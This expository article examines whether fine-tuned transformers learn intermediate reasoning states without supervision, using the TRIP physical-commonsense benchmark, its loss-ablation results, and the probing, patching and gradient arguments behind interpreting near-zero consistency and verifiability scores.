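# Whether fine-tuned transformers learn intermediate states they were not trained on

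## The question and the ways to test it

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns a sequence of words into a prediction. Developers can train a transformer on final answers alone. The model receives a text and produces an answer, and training adjusts the model towards the right one. A person answering the same question would usually work out some intermediate facts first. Researchers have tested whether a transformer also learns to compute those facts when nobody has trained it to report them, using tasks that involve household stories, beakers of liquid, board games and sums.

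*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced TRIP, a dataset of such household stories. In one example, two stories share their first four sentences, in which Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. In Story A she then writes in the book, and in Story B she hears the telephone ring. The end task, the one used for the final score, is to pick the more plausible story, which here is Story A.

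If asked why, most people would point to sentences 2 and 5 of Story B. These sentences conflict because unplugging the telephone leaves it without power, and a telephone needs power to ring. The lack of power is a physical state. Both it and the conflict are intermediate states, which are facts that a person would work out on the way to the answer. TRIP has human-written labels for the answer, the conflict and the physical states, so a researcher can score each separately.

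The separate scores matter because a right answer alone does not show how the model reached it. Suppose the implausible endings happened to mention appliances more often than the plausible ones. A model could then choose Story A because its last sentence mentions no appliance, without relating the ringing to the unplugging. This would be a shortcut, a way to get the end task right on the given data without computing the intended intermediate state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. Even perfect accuracy would not show that a model had learned the intermediate state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the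 example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, which hardly amounts to having a model of the game.

Adding a sentence in which Ann plugs the telephone back in would reveal the difference, because it makes Story B sensible. A model that tracks the power would then accept the story, while a model that reacts to appliances would still reject it. Anyone who wants to rely on the model outside its test set, or to trust an explanation of its answer, needs to find out which kind it is. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply the linguists' distinction between performance and competence to language models in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. They note that a good score may overstate what a system can do, and that a mistake does not always prove that the ability is missing.

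### From a story to an answer

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of typically several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step gathers information from other positions in the text, and a small feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add to the vector *h* that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

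h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. When the model reads the whole story at once, the vector for "telephone" in sentence 5 can reflect the unplugging in sentence 2 only if attention has carried information about it forward. The vectors between input and output are the model's hidden representations, and no engineer decides what the numbers in them stand for.

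What the layers compute depends on their parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Even modest models in 2021 had hundreds of millions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a choice between labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If Story A is correct, a model that gives it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples.

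Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A model that was never trained on the labels for power may still have learned a good deal about plugs and telephones in pretraining. Part of the difficulty in this field is telling what each stage contributed.

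An output head is a small classifier attached to the model that turns hidden representations into named predictions. In its simplest form it computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are parameters of the head and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The system that Storks and colleagues built for TRIP has separate parts that predict physical states, conflicts and the more plausible story. Each prediction has its own loss, and training lowers a weighted sum:

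L = λ_p L_p + λ_f L_f + λ_c L_c + λ_s L_s.

Here L_p scores the states that a sentence requires (the telephone must have power before it can ring), L_f the states that result from a sentence (the telephone has no power after it is unplugged), L_c the pair of conflicting sentences, and L_s the choice of story. The λs are weights that add up to 1. Training on any of the first three terms is intermediate supervision. With L_s alone, the model is trained only on the end task.

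### Four meanings of "the model has learned the state"

When researchers write that a model has or has not learned that the telephone is dead, they may mean any of these:

- A named output head predicts it. The head for "powered" gives the value "false" for the telephone after sentence 2.
- A probe can read it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train afterwards, on a frozen model's hidden representations, to test whether they can recover some piece of information from them.
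- Changing it changes the answer. If a researcher overwrites whatever marks the telephone as dead, the model stops objecting to the ring.
- The model can state it in words. It replies, to a question, that the telephone has no power.

Any of these can hold without the others. For example, developers might fine-tune a model only to choose the story, then attach an untrained "powered" head. The head's weights are random, so its predictions are noise. The hidden vector for "telephone" may still separate plugged-in telephones from unplugged ones quite cleanly, in which case a probe would detect the difference.

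A probe can also succeed when the model does not use the information to produce its answer. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Similarly, the verb "unplugged" leaves a trace in the vectors because it was in the text. A probe can learn to translate that trace into "no power" even if the model chooses its story based on the wording of the last sentence. Erasing the trace from such a model would not change its answers. Likewise, if one transformer has a "powered" head and a story head in parallel, each with its own loss, the power predictions could be right for every sentence while the story head uses other information.

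A model's verbal explanation, or lack of one, may not reflect its hidden representations or how it chose its answer. A classifier that has only output heads cannot produce a sentence, whatever its hidden representations contain. A chatbot might choose Story A by a shortcut and then explain that an unplugged telephone cannot ring, because its training text contains similar explanations.

### Removing a loss

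To test the named head, a researcher builds the system with all its heads but leaves that head's term out of the training sum. For the conflict head, this means dropping L_c, training on the remaining terms, and comparing the head's predictions with the labels and with random guessing. Storks and colleagues ran this test for both conflicts and physical states. If the conflict head still picked out sentences 2 and 5, that would be strong evidence that the rest of the training was enough to teach it the conflict.

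A failure is harder to interpret. The TRIP system adds up the conflict scores within each story and selects the story with the lower sum, so L_s still sends a training signal to the conflict head, but only through these sums. Marking sentences 1 and 3 of Story B would therefore support the story choice just as well as marking 2 and 5.

The same ambiguity is called a reasoning shortcut in neuro-symbolic AI, a field that joins neural networks to explicit logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines this as a situation in which a system predicts labels accurately, and in line with its rules, but gets the underlying concepts wrong. For example, a driving system that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two without increasing its training loss, because the correct action is the same. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives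 an example from arithmetic. If a pair of handwritten digits is labeled only with their sum, 10, nine ordered pairs fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the label doesn't show which is correct. A poor score for an untrained head could therefore mean either that the model lacks the distinction or that it makes the distinction but labels it differently.

### Probing, with control baselines

Probing bypasses the model's output head. To probe for whether the telephone has power, a researcher runs the frozen model over many stories, saves the hidden vector at the word "telephone" each time, and labels each vector according to whether the telephone has power at that point. The researcher then trains a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the labels from some of these vectors, and scores it on stories it has not seen. A linear classifier has the same form as an output head, softmax(*Wh* + *b*),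 but training it leaves the model's hidden representations unchanged. An output head normally trains together with the model, so its errors reshape those representations.

A probe's accuracy means little by itself. If nine out of ten telephones in the stories have power, a classifier that always predicts "powered" is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore compare probes against control baselines, which show how well a probe does when the model has learned nothing relevant. One baseline is the same probe trained on a randomly initialised transformer. Another is the control task, described by Barez and colleagues, which gives the inputs random labels. The probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones is its selectivity. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) added a baseline for stories in which things change.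 It predicts that every object ends up as it began.

The state may also be predictable from the input alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a state as learned only if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. This is a concern with the telephone, because the word "unplugged" alone is nearly enough to predict "no power". A better test would mix stories in which Ann unplugs the telephone and then plugs it in with stories in which she plugs it in and then unplugs it. Both versions contain the same words, so a word count cannot distinguish them.

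How complex the probe should be is a matter of judgement. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records the common view that a linear probe finds features the model uses, while a more complex one risks inferring features the model does not use. The concern about complex probes seems sound, since a large enough classifier could work out the power from leftover traces of the text. But a linear probe can also find features the model does not use, because models can encode a property incidentally. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns for this reason against treating probe accuracy as a measure of what a model relies on. A low score does not prove that the information is absent either, as it may be at another word or in a form the probe cannot read.

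### Intervening on the hidden representation

To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. The most common method is activation patching. Take Story B and a twin of it in which Ann dusts the telephone where she used to unplug it, so that the ring at the end makes sense. Run the model on Story B and save the hidden vectors at "telephone" in sentence 2. Then run it on the twin, and overwrite the vectors at the same place with the saved ones. If the model's plausibility score for the twin drops, those vectors carried something on which the answer depends. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of the components *S* on the input *x* is

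s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x[S ← h̃])),

where *f* is the model, *M* is a score computed from its output, and the bracket means that the saved values *h̃* replace the activations of *S* while everything else runs as normal.

What those vectors carried is a further question, because a telephone that Ann has dusted differs from one that she has unplugged in more than its power supply. Researchers can narrow the swap to the direction that a probe has found. They can also erase that direction. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, then

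h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

removes the component of *h* along *w*. Iterative nullspace projection repeats this step with freshly trained probes to strip out whatever linear trace of the property remains. If the model then gets worse at choosing the story, the erased information probably mattered.

If erasing a fact from the representation changes the answer, the model probably uses that fact, but the erasure may also have removed other information. An unchanged answer is even weaker evidence, because the model may store the same fact in several places or reach the answer by another path when one is blocked. Even a clean positive result shows only that a certain part of the representation matters, not how the model compares sentence 5 with sentence 2.

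Millière and Buckner place these tests within a philosophical account of representation. On this account, a pattern of activity represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. Ordinary probing tests only the first requirement. The third suggests checking whether errors in the state occur together with matching errors in the answer. For example, if the model has mistakenly marked the unplugged telephone as live, it should accept that the telephone rings.

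### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model which sentences conflict, or whether the telephone has power after sentence 2. This requires a model that can write text, but no access to its internals. A correct reply shows that the model can derive the state when asked. It doesn't show whether the model had already derived the state when it chose the story, because the question adds new text and sets off a new computation.

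Asking the model for its reasons is even less reliable. Barez and colleagues list several ways such self-reports fail. For example, a model can give a coherent explanation that does not match its internal computation, or contradictory explanations when someone rephrases the question. The survey recommends using an intervention to check what a model reports. If the model's stated reason for rejecting Story B is that the telephone had no power, changing the information about the power should change its choice. A wrong reply proves little by itself, because a model may use information that it cannot put into words.

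## The TRIP experiment with training signals removed

When Storks and colleagues published the TRIP study in November 2021, large language models had already matched human accuracy on many tests of language understanding. Most of those tests scored only the end task. They wanted to score the underlying reasoning as well, and to find out what a system would learn when trained without one kind of label. Storks's doctoral dissertation, *Coherent Physical Commonsense Reasoning in Foundational Language Models* (2024), describes the same experiments more fully.

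### The stories and their labels

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the plausible stories. Each story needed at least five simple sentences about concrete actions in one of six everyday places, such as a kitchen, a garage or a park. The instructions ruled out mental actions such as thinking or liking, because nobody can picture them unambiguously. Other workers then replaced one sentence in each story to make the story physically impossible.

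The replacement had to make sense when read alone. "Ann heard the telephone ring" qualifies because it is impossible only if the reader knows the telephone was unplugged earlier in the story. "Mary fried eggs on the printer" would not qualify, because a model could reject it just for its unusual combination of words.

The finished dataset has 675 plausible stories and 1,472 implausible ones, averaging about five sentences each. The researchers set aside 322 of the implausible stories for validation (testing during development) and 351 for the final test. Each implausible story is paired with the plausible story it came from, so the validation set contains 322 choices. The dataset was small by 2021 standards, but the researchers focused on labelling each story in depth.

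One annotator marked the conflicting sentences in every implausible story. Most stories have exactly one such pair, and the average is 1.2. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 random stories from the training data, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.929. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so 0.929 means that people hardly ever disagree about which sentences conflict.

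Labeling the physical states took far more work. The researchers chose 20 attributes that cover most of the conflicts in the stories. The five for people are location, hygiene, and whether the person is conscious, dressed or wet. The fifteen for objects are location and whether the object exists, works, has power, contains something, can move, or is clean, wet, hot, solid, open, running, mixed, edible or in pieces. For each person or object in each sentence, the labels give the value of each relevant attribute before the event (the precondition) and after it (the effect). In "John cut the cooked potato in half", the potato must be solid beforehand and is in pieces afterwards. The dataset has about 36,600 such labels.

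An annotator labelled the training stories by hand. For the validation and test stories, classifiers trained on those labels produced drafts, which a person then corrected. On a sample of 157 sentences, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 for the physical states. That is good agreement but lower than for the conflicts, so any score that depends on the physical states is measured against somewhat less certain labels.

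The state labels also don't account for every conflict. Storks separates explicit conflicts, in which the effect of one sentence contradicts the precondition of a later one, from implicit conflicts, in which the labels don't contradict each other directly. The telephone story contains an explicit conflict. In a story with an implicit conflict, Tom puts soup in the microwave and later eats the cold soup. The first sentence suggests that the soup will get hot but doesn't say so.

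### From a sentence to a choice of story

The researchers built the same system around three pretrained transformers: BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The BERT and RoBERTa versions they used have roughly 350 million parameters each, and the DeBERTa version has 140 million. The system processes a pair of stories in four steps.

1. **Embedding.** The system pairs each sentence with each person or object in it. The pretrained transformer receives the name, such as "telephone", followed by the sentence, and produces a vector for the telephone in that sentence.
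2. **Physical states.** Forty small output heads, one precondition head and one effect head per attribute, use this vector to predict the states before and after the sentence.
3. **Conflict.** The conflict head is itself a transformer with six layers, which the researchers call the conflict detector. For each person or object, it takes the sequence of sentences in the story. Each sentence enters as the vector from step 1 joined to the raw scores from the state heads. For each sentence, the detector outputs the probability that it conflicts with another.
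4. **Story choice.** The system adds up the conflict probabilities in each story and favours the story with the lower total.

The pretrained transformer receives only one sentence at a time, so its vector for "telephone" in sentence 5 cannot contain information about the unplugging in sentence 2. Only the conflict detector can combine information from the two sentences.

If C_A and C_B are the totals for the two stories, the probability of choosing Story A is

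P(A) = e^(−C_A) / (e^(−C_A) + e^(−C_B)).

Storks and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Mary cracks an egg into a pan in sentence 2 and hard-boils it in sentence 4. In their diagram, the detector gives the egg conflict probabilities of 0.11, 0.97, 0.30, 0.94 and 0.22 over the five sentences, which add up to 2.54. If the egg's total were 0.60 in the plausible version, where Mary fries it, the system would choose that version with a probability of 0.87, counting the egg alone. The step that turns the totals into a choice has no parameters of its own, so the system can improve its choice of story only by changing the conflict probabilities.

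Training minimizes the joint loss, a weighted sum of the precondition, effect, conflict and story losses. Storks gives the weights as λ_p = λ_f = 0.4/20 = 0.02 for each of the 20 attributes, and λ_c = λ_s = 0.1. The two state losses, precondition and effect, therefore carry 80% of the total weight across all attributes, and the conflict and story losses carry 10% each. When the researchers removed either the conflict loss or the story loss, they raised the other's weight from 0.1 to 0.2. When they removed both state losses, they weighted the conflict and story losses equally.

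### Three nested scores

For each pair of stories, the system can earn up to three points of credit, each harder to get than the one before:

- **Accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the system chooses the plausible story.
- **Consistency** is the share in which it also identifies the conflicting sentences in the implausible story.
- **Verifiability** is the share in which it also predicts correct physical states for those sentences.

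In the telephone story, the system has to choose Story A, mark sentences 2 and 5 of Story B, and predict that the telephone has no power after sentence 2 but needs it in sentence 5. The system must predict at least one non-default state among the effects of the earlier sentence and the preconditions of the later one, and every non-default prediction there must be right. If it correctly marked the telephone as unpowered but wrongly marked it as wet, it would lose the verifiability point.

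Verifiability cannot exceed consistency, which cannot exceed accuracy. If a system always reached its answer through the right conflict and states, all three would be equal. A wide gap means that many right answers come without correct supporting predictions from the other heads.

### Results with each loss removed

Storks and colleagues trained the system with all four losses and with three parts of the training signal removed. The scores below are percentages on the validation set. The random baseline predicts randomly at every level, and its scores are averages over ten runs.

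| Training losses | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random baseline) | – | 47.8 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| All four | BERT | 78.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| All four | RoBERTa | 75.2 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| All four | DeBERTa | 74.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Without story loss | BERT | 73.9 | 28.0 | 9.0 |
| Without story loss | RoBERTa | 73.6 | 22.4 | 10.6 |
| Without story loss | DeBERTa | 75.8 | 24.8 | 7.5 |
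| Without conflict loss | BERT | 50.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without conflict loss | RoBERTa | 49.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without conflict loss | DeBERTa | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without state losses | BERT | 75.2 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Without state losses | RoBERTa | 71.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Without state losses | DeBERTa | 72.4 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

With all four losses, the systems chose the right story about three times out of four. But their consistency was below that of random guessing, even though training included labels for the conflicts. RoBERTa chose the right story in 242 of the 322 pairs and got the whole chain right in three of them.

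**Without the story loss**, the lower levels improved sharply. RoBERTa's consistency rose from 6.8% to 22.4%, and its verifiability rose from 0.9% to 10.6%, or from three pairs to 34. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa, and rose by one point for DeBERTa. These changes are small for a set of 322 pairs, where a score of 75% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The researchers concluded that training on the end task can raise accuracy while making the underlying reasoning much harder to interpret. They suggested the story loss may lead the system to use statistical cues in the wording as a shortcut, but did not test this.

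Removing the story loss also doubled the weight on the conflict loss, which could account for part of the gain in consistency. The researchers searched over learning rates and lengths of training and kept the run with the highest verifiability, using accuracy to break ties. For BERT and DeBERTa with all four losses, every run had zero verifiability, so they chose by accuracy, and the discarded runs may have had better consistency. This selection problem doesn't affect the gain in verifiability, because the researchers selected for the highest verifiability under both settings.

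**Without the conflict loss**, accuracy fell to between 49.7% and 52.2%, about chance, and no system identified the right conflict in any pair it got right. Training still included the state and story labels. The researchers took this as clear evidence that the system does not learn to detect conflicts from the story loss. They also noted that accuracy had to suffer, because the story choice depends directly on the conflict detector's output. Since verifiability was zero in every run, the scores in the table come from the runs with the best accuracy in the whole search. The zero for conflicts has to be read in light of the fact that the story labels failed to teach this system even the end task.

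The transfer did work in the other direction. The systems trained without the story loss were never given labels for which story was plausible, yet they chose correctly in 73.6% to 75.8% of pairs. Storks also plots RoBERTa's story loss during this training, and it generally falls even though it is not part of the objective. Conflict labels largely settle the choice of story because they specify which of the detector's probabilities should rise, whereas a story label only requires one story's total to be lower than the other's.

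Without the state losses, the systems still reached accuracies of 71.4% to 75.2%, but verifiability fell to zero. The researchers found the zero unsurprising, since the heads had no labels from which to learn what "power" or "solid" meant. Because accuracy had barely changed, they concluded that a system could choose the right story without being able to produce correct physical states to support it. BERT's consistency was 17.4%, well above both the random baseline and its own 2.8% with all four losses, while RoBERTa's was only 2.5%. BERT, at least, could find some conflicts without any training on the physical states of the objects.

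For the final test, the researchers used only the best setting, which left out the story loss. Accuracy was 70.9% for BERT and 72.9% for both RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Consistency ranged from 19.1% to 22.2% and verifiability from 6.6% to 9.1%, while random guessing scored 10.7% on consistency and 0.0% on verifiability. Most scores were slightly lower than on the validation set, but the pattern was the same. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023) reports that systems built in 2022 and trained on TRIP's labels came close to perfect accuracy but reached at most 77.3% consistency and 32.4% verifiability.

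### Where the best system fails

The researchers then looked at the errors of RoBERTa trained without the story loss, the system with the highest verifiability. Its results on the validation pairs break down as follows:

- In 10.6%, the story, the conflict and the states were all right.
- In 11.8%, the story and the conflict were right but the states were not.
- In 19.9%, the story and the states were right but the system missed the conflict.
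- In 31.4%, only the story was right.
- In the remaining 26.4%, the system chose the wrong story.

For over 40% of its right answers, the system therefore identified neither the right conflict nor the right states. In 31.1% of all pairs, including some where it chose the wrong story, it predicted the right states for the two conflicting sentences but did not detect that they conflicted. In a telephone story, for example, it would correctly predict "no power" after sentence 2 and "needs power" in sentence 5 but miss the conflict between them.

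Storks and colleagues show one success and one partial success. In the successful example, Tom cuts up a box with scissors and then puts the scissors back in the box. The system marked these two sentences and predicted that the box was in pieces after the first and had to be open for the second. This answer is fully verifiable. In the other example, Ann realises that the washing machine is broken and then turns it on. The system found the right pair of sentences but predicted no states for the first, missing that the machine did not work. For the second, it predicted that the machine was already running before Ann turned it on.

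The state heads performed moderately well when scored separately. The best systems had macro-F1 scores between 51% and 57% on the physical states and between 64% and 70% on the conflicts. Macro-F1 balances false alarms against misses and gives each possible label equal weight. In a supplementary analysis, Storks reports a macro-F1 of 81% for whether an object has to be open before an event, but only 33% for whether it has to be hot. With three possible values, a head could score about 33% by always predicting the most common one.

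Predicting an attribute well did not necessarily help the system find conflicts. Whether a device is running was one of the easier attributes, with a macro-F1 of 0.69, but only 12 of the system's 46 correct predictions belonged to a conflict it detected. The researchers contrast this with wetness, where the share was 3 of 7 (42.9%) despite a lower macro-F1, but seven predictions are weak evidence of a difference between attributes. For power, the attribute in the telephone story, the share was 20 of 65.

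Storks also reports results on the test stories when the researchers removed one of the conflict detector's two inputs, either the vectors from the pretrained transformer or the scores from the state heads. These systems used slightly simpler labels for location, so their scores don't match the main results exactly. When the state scores were removed, RoBERTa's consistency fell from 23.4% to 17.7%, while DeBERTa's rose from 20.2% to 24.5% and BERT's rose by about one point. Removing the vectors lowered consistency much more, to 3.4% for BERT, 6.6% for DeBERTa and zero for RoBERTa, all below random guessing.

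The systems in this experiment were trained on both state and conflict labels, but the detector still relied heavily on the vectors rather than on the named states. Storks suggests that the predicted states may not be sufficient for learning to detect conflicts, or that the system may have failed to use them. Both could be true. Matching labels cannot find implicit conflicts such as the cold soup, and errors in the state heads would make matching unreliable for many explicit ones. The state labels may also have helped indirectly, since training on them changes the vectors that the detector receives.

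### RoBERTa trained directly on the end task

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa without the state and conflict heads to choose the story. It reached up to 97% accuracy, about 20 points above the best tiered system. The story labels therefore contained enough information for RoBERTa to learn the end task, although the tiered RoBERTa without the conflict loss stayed at 49.7%.

Since the simpler model has no conflict or state heads, it has no consistency or verifiability score. The researchers said this raised questions about whether its high accuracy was valid. Their doubt is reasonable, because workers wrote the implausible sentences to break a story, and such sentences may share features that a model could use to identify them. But the researchers did not show that the model relied on such features, and a model that had learned to track power, wetness and other physical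 states would also score well.

Storks and colleagues concluded that neither conflict detection nor physical states "emerge naturally" when training leaves out their labels. They also concluded that a system can reach high accuracy without reasonable supporting evidence, and that high scores on other tests of commonsense reasoning might hide equally incoherent reasoning. They recommended training systems on several kinds of lower-level evidence together instead of relying on the end task.

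The results directly support the second conclusion, as long as "supporting evidence" means correct outputs from the named heads. The first conclusion is narrower than it may appear, because the researchers never trained a tiered system on the story loss alone. The run without the conflict loss still had the state labels, which made up most of the joint loss, and the run without the state losses still had the conflict labels. Each run therefore tested whether one kind of intermediate state would appear when the system had labels for the other. Only the 97% RoBERTa in the study learned from the story labels alone.

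The researchers did not examine that model's hidden representations. They did not train a probe to read the conflict or the power supply from them, although TRIP has all the labels a probe would need. They also did not change the representations to see whether the answer would change.

Storks describes a behavioural test of other models fine-tuned only on an end task. One of its datasets is ART, in which two three-sentence stories differ in the middle sentence and the model has to judge which is less plausible. The test also gives the model shorter pieces of both stories, and the model should choose confidently only when a piece contains the sentences that make one story implausible. RoBERTa judged 87.8% of the full stories correctly, but only 55.0% when it also had to respond correctly to every piece. This suggests that many of its right answers did not depend on the sentences that people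 would point to. However, the labels were less reliable than TRIP's, with a kappa of only 0.30 between annotators. The model had also been trained on complete stories, so some of its errors may have occurred because the pieces were unfamiliar.

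## How to read a near-random score on an intermediate step

With the conflict loss removed, TRIP's systems had a consistency of zero, and with the state losses removed, they had a verifiability of zero. It is tempting to conclude that the models never worked out the conflicts or the states. But a poor score from a named output head has several possible explanations, and only one of them is that the model lacks the information. For the telephone story, they are:

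- **The information is absent.** Nothing in the model distinguishes a telephone with power from one without.
- **Nothing ties the head to the labels.** The model makes the distinction, but the output named "powered" stands for something else.
- **The information is present but unused.** The model registers that the telephone is dead and then ignores this when it looks for a conflict.
- **Training failed altogether.** The model did not learn the end task either.
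- **The score cannot register partial success.** The model flags sentence 5 but misses sentence 2, and gets no credit.

Several of these can be true together. The published results and some simple algebra go a long way towards sorting them out for TRIP.

### A run that did not learn the end task

Without the conflict loss, the three systems chose the right story in 49.7% to 52.2% of the 322 validation pairs. The standard error for a system that guesses is

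√(0.5 × 0.5 / 322) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. All three scores are within one standard error of 50%, so they cannot be told apart from guessing. The question was whether a model that learns to choose the right story also learns to find the conflict. This run cannot answer it, because none of its systems learned to choose the right story.

The scores are suspiciously close to 50%, given that Storks and colleagues picked each one as the best accuracy from a search over learning rates and lengths of training. The best of even five independent guessers would usually score about 53%. The best RoBERTa model from the search scored 49.7%, and the best of five guessers would score that low only about once in 40 tries. This suggests that many of the models in the search gave much the same answers, perhaps by always choosing the story in the same position.

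The consistency score of zero supports the same conclusion. Random guessing would score 11.3%, or about 36 of the 322 pairs. A conflict detector would score zero if its outputs barely varied from sentence to sentence, because it would then flag either every sentence or none. Such a detector would also explain the accuracy.

A system trained on conflict labels can get the same zero score if its training fails. In *Pretrained Commonsense Language Models and Memory Networks for TRIP*, an unpublished student report, Khalifa and Tavernor replaced the 40 state heads with small memory networks and trained the system on the state and conflict labels. They ran short of graphics memory, so they shrank the networks and switched to a simpler optimiser. Training was also very slow and their time was limited, so they stopped after two passes through the data. Accuracy was about 40%, and consistency was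 practically zero. This result is not evidence that conflict labels cannot teach a transformer to detect conflicts.

It isn't clear why the tiered RoBERTa failed when a plain RoBERTa reached 97% on the same task. The tiered system has to train a new six-layer conflict detector from random parameters, using 799 implausible training stories and a story loss with only a fifth of the total weight. Transformers can also be slow to learn a multi-step task without intermediate labels.

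### Why a story label cannot locate a conflict

Suppose the training had worked. The system's design still gives little reason to expect the right conflicts. Let Story A be the plausible one, let c_i be the detector's output for sentence *i* of Story B, and let C_A and C_B be the totals for the two stories. The story loss is then

L_s = −log P(A) = log(1 + e^(C_A − C_B)).

Its gradient with respect to any single output in Story B is

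∂L_s/∂c_i = −P(B), where P(B) = 1 − P(A).

The right-hand side does not depend on *i*, so training pushes the outputs for all five sentences up with the same force, whether or not the sentences belong to the conflict. In Story A, it pushes every output down with that force. If the detector covers several people and objects, the same holds for all of their outputs.

The table shows what this means for the telephone story when every output for Story A is zero.

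| Outputs for the five sentences of Story B | Total | P(A) | Story loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 (the real conflict) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 (the wrong pair) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (the ringing only) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The first three rows have the same loss, but only the first identifies the conflicting sentences. At the usual cut-off of 0.5 for this kind of classifier, the detector in the second row flags nothing. The last row has by far the lowest loss. The story loss therefore doesn't depend on where the conflict is, and it is lower for a detector that flags the whole story than for one that finds the right two sentences.

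Each output c_i comes from a sigmoid function, so the gradient for its raw score includes a factor of c_i(1 − c_i). This factor depends on the output's current value, not on whether the sentence conflicts with anything.

Gradient descent changes the detector's parameters, which all the sentences share, so differences in wording can still lead to different outputs. But the two stories in a pair differ in only one sentence. If the detector gives a shared sentence the same output in both stories, the upward push from Story B and the downward push from Story A cancel exactly. Training then mainly pushes the detector to flag the replaced sentence, here the ringing. A detector that flagged only the replaced sentence in every implausible story would have 100% accuracy and zero consistency.

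The same algebra may help explain why consistency was so low when the researchers trained with all four losses. The conflict loss pushes the outputs for sentences 1, 3 and 4 of Story B towards zero, while the story loss pushes them up. This opposition is a simpler explanation than the statistical cues that Storks and colleagues suspected, though how strongly the two losses oppose each other would depend on how the code averages the conflict loss over sentences.

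### Heads with interchangeable names

For the physical states, the problem is what the outputs are called. Of the 20 attributes, 18 are something other than location, and each of these has a precondition head and an effect head. That makes 36 heads, each of which chooses between "true", "false" and "unknown". Let *z* be the three raw scores from one of these heads. The conflict detector first passes them through a linear layer, which computes *Vz* plus a constant. Now let *P* be a matrix that reorders the three scores, and make two changes at once:

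z → Pz, and V → VP⁻¹.

The detector then receives VP⁻¹Pz = Vz, as before, so its conflict outputs, the choice of story, and the conflict and story losses don't change. But the head may now output "true" where it used to output "false". Only the state losses could differ between the two versions, and this run didn't include them.

Three values have six possible orders, so 36 heads allow 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, equivalent ways of naming the states. Initialisation draws a head's three outputs from the same random distribution, and training treats them alike, so every order is equally likely. Even if every head had learned to track its attribute perfectly, the chance that all of them used the human names would be about one in 10²⁸. The heads also may not have learned three clean categories, because the same cancellation works for any invertible matrix, including one that blends "true" with "unknown".

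When a system is trained without the state losses, its heads by design do not use the human names for the states. Even a system that tracked every state perfectly would therefore be expected to have a verifiability of about zero. The zero does not show whether BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa encoded that the telephone was dead.

The state heads may have been even less trainable than the design suggests. Khalifa and Tavernor noticed that the heads' weights never changed in the original TRIP code, because it kept the heads in an ordinary Python list and the optimiser did not receive their parameters. They reported that fixing this made no significant difference in the few tests they had time to run.

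Fixed, random heads can produce correct states if the transformer is trained with state losses. These losses send a training signal through a fixed head to the transformer below it, which can learn to produce vectors that make that head give the right answers. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found something similar in small two-layer transformers. They left the layers and the output layer at their random starting values and trained only the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token and its position. Test accuracy was 100% on looking up a value in a long sequence, adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance, but only 1.2% on addition modulo 199. In the TRIP run without state losses, nothing trained the transformer to fit the random heads, so their named predictions would have remained noise.

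The way a system combines its token vectors can also change a score. Khalifa and Tavernor replaced the pretrained transformer with COMET, a language model trained on commonsense facts about causes, effects and intentions. When they averaged COMET's token vectors into one, consistency on the test set was 1.2% and accuracy was 58.9%. Taking the largest value in each dimension instead, with the same pretrained model, raised consistency to 11.7% and accuracy to 74.4%. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that COMET's vectors contained no useful information about conflicts.

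### A reasoning shortcut in miniature

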